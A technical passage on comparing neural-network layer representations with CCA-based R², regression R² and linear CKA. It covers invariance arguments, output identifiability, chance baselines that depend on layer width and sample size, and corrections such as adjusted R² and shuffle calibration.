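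Klabunde and colleagues recommend ridge CCA for nearly collinear layers. It helps in the near-duplicate example, where the second direction has a λ of only 0.0000005 and even a penalty of 0.01 reduces that direction's factor to 0.00005. But Kornblith and colleagues consider canonical ridge less useful for exploratory comparisons, because someone has to choose the penalties. Cross-validation, which tries different penalties on held-out inputs, takes a lot of computation, and the resulting score would be biased by the sample size. It also selects the penalty that makes the mapping between two layers generalise best, and Kornblith and colleagues argue that a better mapping can come with a less clear meaning of "similarity".

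## What the scores ignore, and whether they should

R²_CCA is invariant to any invertible linear transformation of either layer, while R²_LR is invariant only to such transformations of the predictor. This invariance is an advantage only if layers that differ by such a transformation can be treated as equivalent for the purpose at hand. Researchers have disagreed about whether they can since they began using CCA on neural networks.

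### What the next layer can undo

Kornblith and colleagues attribute the argument for invariance to Raghu and colleagues. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. Such a layer computes σ(XW + β), where X contains the incoming activations, W the weights and β a constant for each neuron, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. If the activations change from X to XA, and the weights from W to A⁻¹W, then

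(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW

and the output is the same as before. In the running example, we could multiply x₂ by ten and divide the next layer's weights on x₂ by ten, and nothing downstream would change. On this view, a score that reacts to the change is measuring an arbitrary choice of units.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) tests the argument on trained fully connected and convolutional networks. Inserting invertible transformations left the networks' predictions unchanged but substantially distorted the cosine similarities between inputs and changed which inputs were nearest neighbours. The paper concludes that researchers should either use quantities that are unchanged by such transformations, as canonical correlations are, or choose a coordinate system explicitly.

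For many hidden layers, however, the argument covers more transformations than the network could produce. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its constant by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Rescaling neurons this way, or reordering them, leaves the network's function unchanged if the next layer compensates. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses these two changes to test similarity measures on pairs of networks known to compute the same function. But adjusting the incoming weights of ReLU neurons cannot in general mix their outputs, because the ReLU of a sum is not always the sum of the ReLUs. For 1 and −1, the ReLU of the sum is 0, while the sum of the ReLUs is 1. A general mixture requires an extra linear step in the network.

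Kornblith and colleagues point out that a score that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of individual neurons must ignore every invertible linear transformation. This is because the singular value decomposition factors every invertible matrix into rotations and a rescaling of individual neurons.

Linear CKA ignores rotations but not all linear transformations, so it changes under some rescalings that leave the network's function intact. The same is true of R²_LR when the target is transformed. In the running example, multiplying x₂ by ten roughly halves the R²_LR for predicting X from Y, even though the next layer could undo the change exactly.

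### Training, principal components and distances

Kornblith and colleagues reply that the scale of a direction affects training, even if a finished network could compensate for it. The simplest case is a linear readout with weights w, which gradient descent trains to fit a target z. Each step changes w by ηXᵀ(z − Xw), where η is the step size. If λᵢ is the squared singular value of X for direction i, the remaining error along that direction shrinks by a factor of

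1 − ηλᵢ

at every step. In the running example, λ is 100 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. With η = 0.01, the readout fits the part of the target along x₁ in a single step, but it needs 17 steps to halve the error along x₂. If it trained on the orthonormal basis Q_X instead, both errors would shrink at the same rate. R²_CCA compares layers as if they had this form, so it discards the difference in speed.

If training continued until the error vanished, the speed would not matter for this readout. But Kornblith and colleagues note that the solution depends on the scale of the inputs when training stops early, or when the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. They also cite the popularity of batch normalisation as evidence that training is sensitive to scale. Rotations, by contrast, do not affect gradient descent in the linear case, and in a network whose random starting weights favour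 no direction, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged.

Kornblith and colleagues next argue from experiment that the scale of directions is not arbitrary. If it were, separate training runs should arrive at different scales. They trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave each test image a colour based on its position on the first two principal components of a layer in one network, then plotted the images on the first two components of the same layer in the other. The colours still varied smoothly across the plot, so the two networks had similar leading components. They also found that the subspace the two networks shared consisted mainly of high-variance directions. In the second-to-last layer, which had 64 neurons, this subspace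 had about ten dimensions, one for each class.

Recurring components could still be unimportant to the network, so Kornblith and colleagues add an argument about distances. The distance between two inputs' activations depends mostly on the large principal components, so it is similar across networks. It is also useful for training image-generating systems, where engineers often compare two pictures by the distance between their activations in a trained classifier, a technique known as perceptual loss. R²_CCA ignores these distances.

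All three arguments apply to R²_CCA. Suppose X has ten principal components, and the first five hold 95% of its variance. R²_CCA is 0.5 whether Y contains only the first five or only the last five. R²_LR for predicting X from Y is 0.95 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so it depends on which of X's components Y matches.

These arguments count against R²_LR only on the predictor's side. It would still be 0.95 if the five matching directions had the lowest variance in Y, even though a readout would then learn them slowly and they would barely affect distances. The opposing argument, about the next layer's weights, counts against R²_LR only on the target's side, where the score changes under transformations that the next layer can undo.

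*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) follows Kornblith and colleagues in holding that a similarity measure should ignore rotation and uniform rescaling but not arbitrary linear transformations, whereas *Gauge Freedom* treats all invertible linear transformations as equivalent. The two positions suit different questions. Scale matters when asking which features dominate a layer or which ones a new readout would learn first, but not when asking what information a linear readout could extract from a finished layer, as long as noise and rounding are negligible. Invariance to all invertible linear transformations also has a practical drawback, since R²_CCA is uninformative for layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

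### Agreement between linear readouts

Harvey and colleagues make the question about readouts precise by measuring how much two layers agree on a target z. They fit z by least squares from each layer and take the inner product of the two fits, zᵀP_XP_Yz, where P_X and P_Y are the projections onto the layers' column spaces.

Now average over many possible targets, and let K = E[zzᵀ] be the matrix that describes how the target's values on different inputs vary together. The average agreement is tr(P_XKP_Y). Dividing by the geometric mean of each layer's agreement with itself gives

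tr(P_XKP_Y) / √(tr(P_XK) tr(P_YK))

If the target's values are uncorrelated across inputs and have unit variance, K is the identity matrix. The ratio then reduces to R²_CCA for layers of equal width.

With such targets, two nearly identical photographs of the same dog would get unrelated values. Harvey and colleagues suggest drawing targets from a Gaussian process instead, a random function that gives similar values to similar inputs. A length-scale parameter sets how similar the inputs must be to get similar values. As the length scale shrinks towards zero, K approaches the identity matrix, so R²_CCA corresponds to the least smooth targets possible.

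When only some targets matter, R²_CCA can understate or overstate how well two layers agree on them. Suppose layers X and Y have 100 dimensions each, share ten directions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular. R²_CCA is 0.1, but if every target of interest is a weighted sum of the ten shared directions, both layers fit every target perfectly and their agreement is 1. If the layers share ninety directions, R²_CCA is 0.9, but X perfectly fits any target in its other ten directions, while Y explains none of that target's variance.

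R²_LR fits the same scheme when the targets are the neurons of X themselves. K is then proportional to XXᵀ, and the ratio above becomes the square root of R²_LR. High-variance neurons count for more because they are larger targets. This makes R²_LR a natural choice when X is a set of measurements that someone wants to reproduce. It is less natural when X is one of two networks being compared, since the size of a neuron's activations need not reflect its importance to any task.

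Harvey and colleagues also consider the targets on which two layers agree most and least. For targets of length one, the highest and lowest agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(P_XP_Y + P_YP_X). In the running example, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.48 and −0.12. They sum to 1.36, which is also the sum of the squared canonical correlations, and R²_CCA is half of that.

The value of 1 comes from a target along the direction both layers share. The negative value comes from a target in the plane of the second pair of canonical variables, which are 53° apart. This target correlates positively with one and negatively with the other, so the best readouts from the two layers partly oppose each other. An average of 0.68 therefore includes targets on which the readouts agree perfectly and others on which they disagree. For a known task, a researcher can compute zᵀP_XP_Yz from the task's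 labels.

### Models with identical outputs

A separate argument for linear invariance starts from a network's outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that assign each label y a probability proportional to

exp(f(x)ᵀg(y))

The embedding f(x) is the final vector representation of input x, and the unembedding g(y) is the vector for label y. Their inner product is the label's logit. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, with one label for each possible next token, and so do many image classifiers.

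If we replace every f(x) with Af(x) and every g(y) with A⁻ᵀg(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse, all the logits stay the same. Linearly related embeddings can therefore produce identical outputs. The identifiability theorem, which Nielsen and colleagues take from earlier work, is the converse. If two models satisfy a diversity condition, have embeddings of the same dimension M, and give identical probabilities for every input and label, then their embeddings are related by an invertible linear transformation.

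To see why, choose a reference label y₀. The log of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀ is f(x)ᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)), and this must be equal in the two models. Now choose M other labels and let the columns of L be the differences g(y) − g(y₀) for the first model, with L′ the same for the second. Then

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

for every input x. If L is invertible, f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x), which is a linear transformation of f′(x). The diversity condition guarantees that some choice of labels makes L invertible. It also requires the embeddings to vary in all M dimensions, which makes the transformation itself invertible.

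Judged by the outputs, CCA has the right invariance for these models. Two models with identical output distributions can have embeddings that differ in scale and in the distances between inputs, but all their canonical correlations are 1. R²_LR is also 1 in both directions, because each embedding predicts the other perfectly, whereas linear CKA can be lower.

The diversity condition requires more labels than embedding dimensions. GPT-2 meets it easily, with about 50,000 tokens and at most thousands of embedding dimensions, but a ten-class image classifier with hundreds of neurons in its last hidden layer does not. The theorem also applies only to the final embeddings and unembeddings, so it doesn't support using CCA on intermediate layers. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for those layers as an open problem.

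Even for final embeddings, CCA ignores more kinds of change than the theorem allows. In the theorem, the change in the embeddings depends on the change in the unembeddings, but CCA compares each set separately. Suppose a second model has the same unembeddings as the first and embeddings twice as large. The canonical correlations between the models are all 1 for both embeddings and unembeddings, but the second model's logits are twice as large. If the first model assigns a probability of 73% to "cat" and 27% to "dog", the second assigns 88% and 12%.

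### Models with nearly identical outputs

Separately trained models almost never have identical outputs, so the practical question is whether nearly identical outputs imply nearly linear relations between embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues prove that they need not, if one measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each input, this is

Σ p(y|x) log(p(y|x) / p′(y|x))

summed over the labels and then averaged over the inputs. It is zero when two models have the same output distributions, and training with the usual classification loss reduces the KL divergence from the data to the model.

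KL divergence multiplies each difference in log-probability by the label's probability, so it almost ignores unlikely labels. Suppose one model gives an image a 99.99% probability of being a cat, 0.009% of being a dog and 0.001% of being a ship, and another model swaps the last two numbers. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0002. But the identifiability proof depends on the ratios between label probabilities, and the ratio of dog to ship changes from 9 in the first model to 1/9 in the second.

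Their construction exploits this gap. The first model has two-dimensional embeddings and places its unembeddings evenly around a circle. The embedding of each input points most nearly towards the unembedding of its own label. The second model rearranges the labels around the circle and moves each cluster of embeddings along with its label. Both models still give every input the same top label, but a different set of labels now lies next to it. Lengthening the unembeddings makes both models more confident without moving the embeddings:

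| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

By the last row, the output distributions are almost the same, yet the embeddings have almost no linear relation. R²_CCA is no higher than the mean canonical correlation, so it is also close to zero. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss on their data while their embeddings are far from linearly related.

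This proves that such models exist, but not that training produces them. To look for the effect in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, again with two-dimensional embeddings. Some classes, such as cats and dogs, were neighbours in every model, but the neighbours of other classes varied. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one model and between automobiles and horses in another. These two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. Since there are only two correlations, R²_CCA must be between 0.30 and 0.51.

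The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than the construction. The two trained models had similar losses, but their output distributions differed, with KL divergences of 1.13 and 1.12 in the two directions. The ten classes are also cramped in two dimensions, so each has few neighbours. On a synthetic task, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may be less severe in large models.

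A follow-up identifies a kind of closeness that does suffice. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits themselves, after centring them for each input. Let d² be the average squared distance between two models' logit vectors, m the number of embedding dimensions, and μ the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. Then

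mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

With m = 10, μ = 2 and d² = 1, the mean canonical correlation is at least 0.95. The logit distance gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones, so it detects the rearrangement that KL divergence misses.

A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no label's probability falls below some minimum τ, but the limit is very loose:

d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL

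If τ is 0.001, a KL divergence of 0.0001 guarantees that d² is at most about 19. With m and μ as above, this guarantees only that the mean canonical correlation is at least 0.05.

The follow-up also shows that the difference can matter in practice. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers on images of birds from 33 classes and also taught them to encode visual attributes, such as crest colour, in their ten-dimensional embeddings. Some students learned to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising KL divergence, while others learned to match its logits. The researchers then trained linear classifiers on each model's embeddings to test whether the students had also encoded the attributes.

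| Model | Bird class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Random guessing would give an attribute accuracy of about 0.03. The KL students matched the teacher on bird classes but lost nearly all the linearly readable information about attributes. Their low canonical correlations reflected this loss, which class accuracy did not reveal. The other students had correlations of 0.99, but their attribute accuracies were still 17 to 20 points below the teacher's, so an average correlation near 1 does not guarantee that every readout works equally well. The experiments used image and synthetic data, and whether the result extends to distilling large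 language models remains open.

### What both scores miss

Four photographs are enough to illustrate the main blind spots of R²_CCA and R²_LR. They show a bright cat, a dark cat, a bright dog and a dark dog. One neuron, a₁, responds to the animal, and another, a₂, to the brightness:

| Photograph | a₁ (animal) | a₂ (brightness) |
|---|---|---|
| Bright cat | 1 | 1 |
| Dark cat | 1 | −1 |
| Bright dog | −1 | 1 |
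| Dark dog | −1 | −1 |

The debate over invariance centres on relative scale, which these scores can fail to reflect. Suppose one layer contains 10a₁ and a₂, and another contains a₁ and 10a₂. The bright cat's nearest neighbour is the dark cat in the first layer and the bright dog in the second, so the first layer groups the photographs by animal and the second by brightness. But their column spaces are the same, so R²_CCA is 1 and R²_LR is 1 in both directions, while linear CKA is 0.02. Differences of scale also occur in trained networks, such as those Kornblith and colleagues found between two kinds of Transformer sublayer.

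Neither score detects non-linear relationships between layers. Take a layer with a single neuron c = a₁a₂, which is 1 for the bright cat and the dark dog and −1 for the other two photographs. It is an exact function of a₁ and a₂ but is uncorrelated with both, so R²_CCA and R²_LR are 0. Non-linear versions of CCA can find such relationships by replacing the weighted sums with more flexible functions, using kernels or deep networks, as Han, Matthes and Shen (2026) describe in *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA Under Latent Distributional Priors*.

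A similarity measure can be too flexible. Kornblith and colleagues make this point about mutual information, which is unchanged by any invertible transformation, linear or not. If every layer of a network is invertible, each one retains all the information in the input, so the mutual information is the same between any two layers, adjacent or distant. CCA and regression miss some relations because they allow only linear maps, but this restriction also gives a match some meaning, since a linear map can do little processing of its own.

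Neither score shows which neurons carry a feature. If one layer has a neuron a₁ for the animal and a neuron a₂ for brightness, a second layer with neurons b₁ = a₁ + a₂ and b₂ = a₁ − a₂ has the same column space, so both scores are 1. Deleting a₁ from the first layer removes the information about the animal and leaves brightness intact. Deleting b₁ from the second layer leaves b₂, which explains half the variance of each feature. Deleting one neuron can therefore switch off the network's response to animals in the first layer but not in the second. Comparing individual neurons, as Li and colleagues did, would reveal the difference.

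Finally, the scores do not depend on how a network uses the information the layers share. Suppose two networks each have a layer with neurons a₁ and a₂. The first network's next layer gives a₂ a weight of zero and sorts the photographs by animal, while the second's gives a₁ a weight of zero and sorts them by brightness. The two networks give different outputs for the dark cat and the bright dog, but R²_CCA and R²_LR are both 1 because neither formula includes the later weights. To find out whether a network uses a shared direction, one has to change the activations along it and see whether the output changes.

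## How the number of inputs and neurons distorts the scores

With too few inputs, two unrelated layers can get a perfect score. Each linearly independent neuron adds a dimension to a layer's column space, but with n inputs the centred columns lie in a space of only n − 1 dimensions. As the number of neurons approaches the number of inputs, any two column spaces must overlap.

### When a layer is as wide as the dataset

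Kornblith and colleagues proved the extreme case. Let X and Y be two layers with p neurons each, and let s be any score that is invariant to invertible linear transformations of its first argument. They state the theorem for matrices of rank n. Centred matrices can only reach rank n − 1, but if X and Y both do, a small change to the proof shows that s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every other layer Z:

1. Let the columns of an n × (n − 1) matrix C be an orthonormal basis for the centred vectors. Then X = CX₀ and Y = CY₀, where X₀ and Y₀ each have n − 1 linearly independent rows.
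2. If p is larger than n − 1, add rows to X₀ that are perpendicular to its own rows and independent of one another, until the matrix is square. Call the result X′, and build Y′ from Y₀ in the same way. Both are invertible.
3. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
4. The top n − 1 rows of that equation are X₀A = Y₀, so XA = CX₀A = CY₀ = Y.

Y is therefore an invertible transformation of X, and s cannot tell them apart.

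R²_CCA is 1 whenever Y has rank n − 1, because Y's column space then contains every centred vector and so contains X's column space. Activations from a trained image classifier would therefore score 1 against a table of random numbers of that rank. R²_LR is also 1 for any target when the predictor has rank n − 1, but a wide target doesn't fix the score in the same way, since a narrow predictor can still fit some wide targets better than others.

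If the 290,400 columns of the flattened convolutional layer are independent, R²_CCA can be below 1 only with at least 290,402 inputs. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that a similarity score could require more examples than were used to train the network.

### The score that unrelated layers receive

The distortion begins well before a layer is that wide. Take a centred vector v of length one, and choose an orthonormal basis for the centred vectors whose first p₂ members span Y's column space. The n − 1 squared coordinates of v add up to 1. If Y's column space has a random orientation, no coordinate is favoured, so each squared coordinate averages 1/(n − 1). The R² from predicting v is the sum of the first p₂ of them, so on average

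R² = p₂/(n − 1)

R²_CCA averages this quantity over an orthonormal basis for X, and R²_LR averages it over X's neurons, weighted by their variance. The weights do not depend on Y, so both scores have the same chance baseline, p₂/(n − 1), which depends on the width of the predictor but not the width of the target. With 1,001 inputs, predicting a 100-neuron layer from an unrelated 400-neuron layer gives an R² of 0.4 on average, and the reverse prediction gives 0.1.

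Random orientation is an idealisation that holds exactly for Gaussian data, but a version of the result holds for any data. Suppose X stays fixed and the rows of Y are put in random order, so that the rows of X and Y no longer correspond to the same inputs. Averaged over all possible orders, Y's projection matrix has one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else. Its trace is p₂ and its rows sum to zero, so it must equal p₂/(n − 1) times the projection onto the centred vectors. Every centred target therefore has an average R² of exactly p₂/(n − 1).

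Some of the canonical correlations also have to equal 1. Two subspaces with p₁ and p₂ dimensions inside a space of n − 1 dimensions share at least

p₁ + p₂ − (n − 1)

dimensions, if this number is positive. With two 600-neuron layers and 1,001 inputs, the baseline is 0.6, and at least 200 canonical correlations are exactly 1. The squared correlations add up to 360 on average. The forced ones supply 200, so the other 400 have an average square of 0.4.

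A second try would again give these layers a score of about 0.6. When the column spaces are randomly oriented, the standard deviation of R²_CCA around the baseline is about 0.0006. R²_LR varies more if a few directions hold most of the target's variance. For example, its standard deviation is about 0.007 when the participation ratio is ten.

In the running example, the baseline is 2/3, so the R²_CCA of 0.68 is barely above the average for unrelated layers. Only the correlation of 0.6 was free to vary, and for two randomly oriented planes in three dimensions it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Two unrelated layers would therefore score at least this high 40% of the time.

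Adding a neuron to Y never lowers R²_LR for predicting X, even if the neuron is pure noise, because least squares can give it a weight of zero. Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, proves a similar result for mutual information estimated under Gaussian assumptions, which is −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵢ²) and so depends only on the canonical correlations. Adding uninformative variables always raises the estimate's expected excess over the true value. Rice tested the predicted excess on the daily stock returns of eight carbon-intensive and four financial industries, shifting one group in time to break any real link between them. The estimate then averaged 0.0653, and the predicted excess was 0.0660.

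The width theorem does not apply to linear CKA because linear CKA is invariant only to rotation and uniform rescaling, but it too gives unrelated layers a score above zero. For two unrelated layers, each with p uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, the score on n inputs is roughly p/(n + p), or 0.37 for 600 neurons and 1,001 inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that if two such layers are partially related, however weakly, linear CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and n stays fixed.

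### What the whole list of correlations looks like

An average of 0.1 could come from a few large correlations or from many small ones. In 1980 Kenneth Wachter worked out the distribution of the canonical correlations for independent data when both widths are fixed fractions of a large n. In *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023) stress how strange it looks that most of the sample correlations stay well away from zero when every true correlation is zero.

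Write c₁ = p₁/(n − 1) and c₂ = p₂/(n − 1). If c₁ + c₂ is below 1, the canonical correlations of unrelated layers fill a continuous range whose upper and lower ends are

√(c₂(1 − c₁)) ± √(c₁(1 − c₂))

*Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) gives the same limits in a different notation. For layers of 100 and 400 neurons and 1,001 inputs, the canonical correlations range from about 0.36 to 0.84. All 100 would look substantial to someone used to correlations between single variables.

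The table follows two unrelated 600-neuron layers as the number of inputs grows. The last column is explained below it.

| Inputs | R²_CCA | Mean canonical correlation | Largest canonical correlation | Weakest detectable true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 601 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1,001 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1 | none |
| 3,001 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 6,001 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
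| 12,001 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 60,001 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

When n is large, the mean canonical correlation falls in proportion to 1/√n, much more slowly than R²_CCA, which falls in proportion to 1/n. Even with a hundred inputs per neuron, the mean correlation, which Raghu and colleagues used, has a baseline of 0.08. This is a practical reason to prefer R²_CCA. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* confirms that the squared correlations approach their true values at a rate of 1/n if the widths stay fixed.

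Now suppose that the two layers share one real direction, with a true canonical correlation of t, and are otherwise unrelated. Rice gives the condition for this direction to stand out from the rest:

t⁴ > c₁c₂ / ((1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

Below this threshold, the largest sample correlation is no higher than it would be for unrelated layers. With 6,001 inputs, a true correlation of 0.3 leaves no visible trace at the top of the list. Above the threshold, the direction separates from the others, but its correlation comes out too high. For large n, the squared sample correlation is close to

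t²(1 − c₁ + c₁/t²)(1 − c₂ + c₂/t²)

so with 6,001 inputs, a true t² of 0.5 appears as 0.605. Bykhovskaya and Gorin point out that one can run such a formula backwards to recover the true value. The theory assumes that only a few true correlations are non-zero, however, and two trained networks may well share dozens of directions to different degrees.

The canonical variables are harder to correct. Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that when the widths are fixed fractions of n, the estimated variables do not converge to the true ones as n grows. The estimates lie on a cone around the true variables, and the cone narrows only as the number of inputs per neuron increases. A researcher who looks at which images activate an estimated canonical variable therefore sees a mixture of the real shared direction and noise, even if the correlation is clearly above chance.

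### More inputs or fewer directions

The simplest remedy is to record more inputs. A 600-neuron layer needs 12,001 inputs to bring its baseline down to 0.05, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 training set when they compared layers of two different architectures, because CCA-based scores are sensitive to the number of examples. But a network may respond differently to images it was trained on than to new ones.

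Rows are not always independent inputs. If each grid position serves as an example, 400 photographs give more than a million rows in a 55 × 55 layer, but neighbouring positions cover nearly the same patch, and all positions in a photograph share its lighting and subject. Tokens from the same sentence are also dependent. In these cases, the formula p₂/(n − 1) underestimates the baseline because it treats every row as independent.

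The other way to lower p₂/(n − 1) is to reduce p₂. If we keep 50 principal components of each 600-neuron layer, 1,001 inputs give a baseline of 0.05 instead of 0.6. The shuffling argument still holds, as long as we choose each layer's components without using the other layer. But we are then comparing only high-variance directions, which has the drawbacks of SVCCA. The number of components should also be the same in every comparison, because a rule such as "keep 99% of the variance" might keep 50 components per layer in one pair and 400 in another, giving baselines of 0.05 and 0.4.

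Sparse CCA reduces the freedom to fit noise by allowing only a few neurons to have non-zero weights. Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn, however, that the data may not be sparse. In their application to stock returns, most weights in the leading canonical variables were positive and of similar size. Ridge penalties also limit overfitting, but the score then depends on the penalty.

### Adjusted and held-out R²

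Statisticians have long corrected R² for the number of predictors. The adjusted version is

R²_adj = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − 1 − p₂)

For unrelated layers, 1 − R² averages (n − 1 − p₂)/(n − 1), so R²_adj averages zero. With 600 neurons and 1,001 inputs, the adjustment lowers a raw score of 0.6 to 0 and one of 0.8 to 0.5. It lowers the score in the four-input example from 0.68 to 0.04.

For related layers, the adjusted R²_LR is approximately unbiased. The adjustment is less accurate for R²_CCA because the orthonormal basis for X also comes from the sample. If only a few of the true canonical correlations are above zero, the adjusted R²_CCA is about 1 − p₁/(n − 1) times the true score, which makes it 10% too low for 600 neurons and 6,001 inputs. The adjustment fails for both scores once p₂ reaches n − 1, where its denominator is zero. Just below that point, it greatly amplifies random fluctuations.

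Held-out regression avoids rewarding a fit to noise. One fits the weights on some inputs, predicts X from Y on others, and computes the share of variance explained on the new inputs. This removes the upward bias but introduces a downward one, because the noise in the fitted weights now adds to the error. For unrelated Gaussian layers, the expected score is about

−p₂/(n − p₂ − 2)

where n is the number of inputs used for fitting. With 600 neurons and 1,001 fitting inputs, that is −1.5, so the predictions are far worse than guessing the mean every time. With 6,001 it is −0.11. If the true R² is 0.5, a fit to 6,001 inputs gives about 0.55 in-sample and 0.44 held-out, so computing both scores brackets the truth.

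A ridge penalty brings the held-out score of unrelated layers close to zero, but it makes the score depend on the predictor's variances. The score also depends on the scale of each neuron when p₂ is larger than the number of fitting inputs, because many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly and the software usually picks the set with the smallest weights. Held-out regression can distinguish layers wider than the dataset only because it lacks the invariance that the width theorem assumes.

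CCA can also be computed on held-out data, by finding the canonical weights on one set of inputs, applying them to another set, and correlating each pair of variables there. This removes the forced correlations of 1. For unrelated layers, the held-out correlations are as likely to be negative as positive, so the average should keep their signs. However, noisy weights also lower the correlations of layers that are truly related. The held-out canonical variables are also no longer exactly uncorrelated with one another, so their squared correlations no longer add up to a regression R².

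### Calibrating with shuffled inputs

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a correction that works for any similarity score and needs no formula for its baseline:

1. Compute the score s for the real pairing of inputs.
2. Put the rows of Y in random order and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. The paper recommends at least 200 repetitions.
3. Sort the real score and the K shuffled scores together, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ. With K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 values.
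4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add one, and divide by K + 1. This is the p-value, the probability of a score this high by chance.
5. Report the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

With two 600-neuron layers and 1,001 inputs, τ for R²_CCA is about 0.601. A raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.50, which matches adjusted R² to two digits. They agree because τ is close to the average shuffled score μ, which equals p₂/(n − 1) for R²_CCA and R²_LR. Replacing τ with μ in the formula gives (s − μ)/(1 − μ), which is exactly adjusted R² for these two scores. Shuffling adds a p-value for them, but it is more useful for the mean canonical correlation and PWCCA, whose baselines have no such simple form.

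The paper tested the method on independent random layers with 128 to 2,048 neurons and 128 to 4,096 inputs, with entries drawn from Gaussian and heavier-tailed distributions. Calibrated scores stayed at zero throughout. Among the raw scores, CKA rose steadily with width, while the mean canonical correlation peaked when the number of neurons was close to the number of inputs and then declined roughly as n/p. PWCCA rose towards its maximum and stayed there. SVCCA changed little with width because it kept a fixed number of directions.

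The score declines beyond the peak because the sum of the canonical correlations is divided by the number of neurons, p, instead of by the rank. When layers have more neurons than the dataset has inputs, n − 1 of these correlations are exactly 1, so the score is (n − 1)/p. The decline does not make the layers any easier to distinguish. Calibration does not help, because every shuffled score equals the real one. A calibrated score of zero here means that the test had no power, and is not evidence that the layers are unrelated.

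Shuffling can also correct for the bias that comes from searching for the best match. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and the highest of 144 chance scores is higher than a typical one. In the paper's simulation with unrelated models, the best linear CKA rose as the number of layers went from 2 to 128. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not remove this bias. The solution is to apply the same random order to all layers of the second network in each shuffle, record the highest score across all pairs, and compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima.

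For wide layers of equal width, chance R²_CCA scores vary so little that searching for the best-matching pair barely raises the best score. With 144 independent pairs of 600-neuron layers and 1,001 inputs, the best chance score would be about 0.6015. If the layers differ in width, the search distorts the result more, because the pair with the highest baseline tends to score highest. The "best match" may simply be the pair that includes the widest layer.

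The paper then applied calibration to the claim in its title, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even between models of images and models of text. The researchers compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, using layers with up to eight times as many neurons as there were inputs. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. SVCCA, which they ran on only one family of vision models, also lost its upward trend. For a score based on whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Calibration therefore removed the evidence for growing similarity under the global scores, though all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance.

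Calibrating a score by shuffling single rows assumes that the rows are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as tokens in sentences, the shuffle has to preserve the groups. Shuffling also tests only whether the layers are related at all. Two untrained networks that receive the same photographs can get a significant score because both carry information about the photographs, so a significant score does not show that training made the layers alike.

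The computation is manageable for R²_CCA. Reordering the rows of Y reorders the rows of Q_Y in the same way, so the QR decompositions need to run only once. Each shuffle then requires one matrix product, Q_XᵀQ_Y, and the sum of its squared entries. The mean canonical correlation also requires a new singular value decomposition for each shuffle.

### When only some neurons are recorded

Too few inputs inflate the scores, but recording only some of a layer's neurons can lower them. Suppose a layer has 600 uncorrelated neurons with equal variances, and two laboratories each record 60 of them at random. On average, six neurons appear in both samples. With unlimited inputs, the average R²_CCA between the samples is therefore 6/60, or 0.1, even though both laboratories studied the same layer.

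This matters most in neuroscience, where an experiment may record a hundred neurons in a brain area that has millions. Kang and colleagues studied the case in which the artificial network is fully known and the other side is a sample. Their score keeps only the ten leading principal components of each side, and their result depends on this truncation. Without it, R²_CCA is still 1 when the sampled neurons and the complete layer come from the same population, because the column space of the sample lies inside that of the complete layer.

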